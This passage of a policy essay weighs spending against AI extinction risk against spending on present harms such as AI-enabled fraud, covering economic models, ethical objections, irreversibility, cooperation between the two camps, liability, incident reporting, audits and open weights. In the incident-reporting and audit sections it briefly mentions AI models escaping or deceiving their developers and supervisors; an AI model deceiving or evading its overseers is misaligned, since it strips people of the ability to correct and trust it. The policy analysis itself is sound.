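The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The 0.01 means that spending 1 per cent more on prevention lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. Jones considers the 0.01 plausible but has no data for it. If spending were 100 times less effective, the best level of spending would fall to about 0.018 per cent of GDP. For the United States, that is still around $5 billion a year, roughly 50 times what donors now spend on AI safety research. He finds that spending nothing is best only in some cases, mainly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

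Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid a risk of around 1 per cent, the level they associate with sceptics such as Yann LeCun. But this figure assumes that the risk would be removed completely, which no available policy would do.

These papers support more spending on safety research, which costs only money. Strict GPU limits would also delay any benefits from AI. Jones found earlier that if AI reduces mortality by curing diseases, people may rationally accept fairly large risks to get it. Anyone who uses these models to defend a long halt has to count the patients who would die waiting for cures, as well as the cost of inspectors.

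### Victims with names

In the original example, the extinction programme gives each of 8 billion people a benefit worth 2.5 cents (a 2.5-in-100-million chance of saving a life valued at $1 million). The fraud programme prevents about 10,000 losses of $20,000 each, roughly the average loss in complaints to the FBI. Both benefits total about $200 million, but many people would feel that a government ought to help the 10,000 fraud victims.

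Some philosophers agree, because they deny that very small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to a few. But nearly all public safety works by adding up small benefits. Clean-air rules reduce each person's risk only slightly, and nobody can say afterwards whose life they saved. Each person would also lose their life in an extinction, not 2.5 cents. The objection is stronger when the reduction in risk is tiny and doubtful than when it is substantial. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each person on the same assumptions.

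*Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and three other ethicists, objects to settling the question by calculation. It accepts that trillions of future people count too, but says that "ethics is about more than doing the math". It argues that governments should first ensure that people living now can lead minimally good lives, and should listen to the communities that AI already harms. Like AlgorithmWatch, it objects that talk of annihilation makes present harms look trivial. This is a fair warning about calculations that include 10¹⁶ future people. It is less convincing when the possible victims are already alive, because a catastrophe would kill the world's poorest people along with everyone else.

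Who bears the harm still matters. AI-enabled scams take particular people's savings, and some of those who run the scams are prisoners. A rich investor in AI may never meet either group. Emily Bender has written that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI unless everyone else does first. If so, powerful people have a personal reason to take extinction more seriously than fraud. But fairness is also a reason to restrict AI companies, because their shareholders collect most of the profit from building more powerful models while 8 billion people who never agreed to it share the danger.

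### Losses that nobody can undo

A bank can refund a stolen transfer, and a government that neglects fraud this year can do better next year, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. This is a reason to be more cautious about extinction than its probability alone would justify, because waiting leaves time to learn more. Jones cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if it may do irreversible damage. Acemoglu, an economist, had urged people in 2021 to worry about present AI instead of superintelligence, so one can argue for going slowly without sharing Yudkowsky's fears.

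Scams and extortion can also do irreversible harm. An 80-year-old who loses her savings has no time to earn them again, and a refund cannot help a teenager who has killed himself after sexual extortion. Strict controls on computing might be hard to undo too, if a government used them to entrench its power. This is a reason to prefer steps that a later government can cancel, such as testing requirements or a delay of a few months, over a permanent system of control.

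### Does anyone have to choose?

Many researchers who study AI's present harms want some of the same things as those who fear extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, compare the stereotypes of the two groups with what their members think. They find that both groups distrust technology companies, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, want binding regulation, and worry that faults in today's AI will be hard to remove later. The groups' deepest disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People who study present harms also tend to put the worst-off first, while those who fear extinction tend to count everyone equally, including future generations.

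Bristow and two colleagues recommend several ways for people focused on AI catastrophe and people focused on present harms to work together. A government can give each problem to a separate team, so that nobody has to settle which matters more. The two groups can test disputed claims together, and each can say openly when the other is right. Some critics will cooperate only if people who warn of extinction admit that such warnings benefit AI companies, whether or not the warnings are true. Bristow and colleagues go too far when they say that progress for one group is likely to be progress for the other. They don't estimate the overlap, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of their account.

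*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* suggests how such an overlap could arise. A risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it directly, such as a war between great powers. The paper traces several routes from the AI of 2022:

- Recommendation software spreads false claims and divides the public, which makes it harder to respond to a pandemic.
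- Rivalry over AI between states raises the risk of nuclear war and tempts developers to neglect safety.
- AI surveillance helps a repressive government to make itself permanent.

None of these routes involves fraud. Fraud could plausibly provide another, since people who no longer trust voices on the phone may ignore a real emergency call, but the effect on human survival would be very small. Work on disinformation, surveillance or military AI can plausibly reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. The harm scams do is the only reason for most work against them, but it is a sufficient reason.

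The paper also gives an example of the reverse of what critics describe, citing writers who warned that the urgent problem of Covid-19 was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues set out an argument that goes further. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity only because of human weaknesses, such as carelessness or greed. Reducing those weaknesses, which is worth doing anyway, would therefore reduce the threat. The conclusion is that work on ordinary human problems is nearly all that is needed, and work aimed specifically at superintelligence needs few resources. The philosophers consider that last step open to debate, and it does look weak. People don't make houses safe by removing oxygen, even though every fire needs it, and reducing human greed could likewise take far longer than writing a rule about testing AI models.

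### Measures that could serve both aims

GPU limits do little against fraud, so they are a poor candidate for cooperation. Liability, incident reporting and outside audits are better candidates, although each needs careful design.

Liability could push voice-cloning firms to check for consent and developers of large models to contain their agents. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late, and the threat of one may be too weak to prevent it. If each life is valued at $11.8 million, a disaster that killed a million people would cost almost $12 trillion, more than any company could pay. A company that can't lose more than it owns has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, so liability would have to be combined with rules that apply before any damage occurs.

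Incident reporting could help investigators notice patterns early in both fraud and dangerous AI behaviour. The reporting duties in California and New York apply to developers of very large models, so a small company whose software clones voices for a gang would not have to report anything. A wider law could require such companies to report serious misuse, and frontier developers to report escapes and deception by their models even when nobody was hurt. The two kinds of report should probably go to different staff, because people handling both could miss a report of an AI evading its developer's control among thousands of fraud reports.

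Outside audits already have supporters in both groups. Bristow and colleagues mention an open letter that asked for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to ban or sue independent researchers who test their models in good faith. This would protect researchers who check whether a chatbot will write phishing emails as well as those who check whether it will deceive its supervisors. The tests take different skills, however, and an auditor with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much of each to do.

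### Where the aims conflict

Open-weight models divide the people who care about present harms. Those who study bias often value these models because outsiders can inspect them, whereas fraud investigators worry about copies that no developer supervises. On this question, the investigators agree more with people who fear extinction than with many critics of AI bias. A reasonable compromise would leave small models alone and require tests before anyone releases the weights of the most capable ones. This would do little about scams and would not satisfy people who think even one dangerous release could be fatal.

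Privacy causes a similar split. Stored conversations help investigators trace scam gangs, but a government could also use them to identify its critics, and surveillance is both a present harm and a possible route to permanent dictatorship. Companies could quickly delete most conversations and keep only those that an automated check flags as suspicious, and a court could decide when the police may read them. That would protect most users, but it would make it harder to catch a gang whose conversations each looked harmless on their own.
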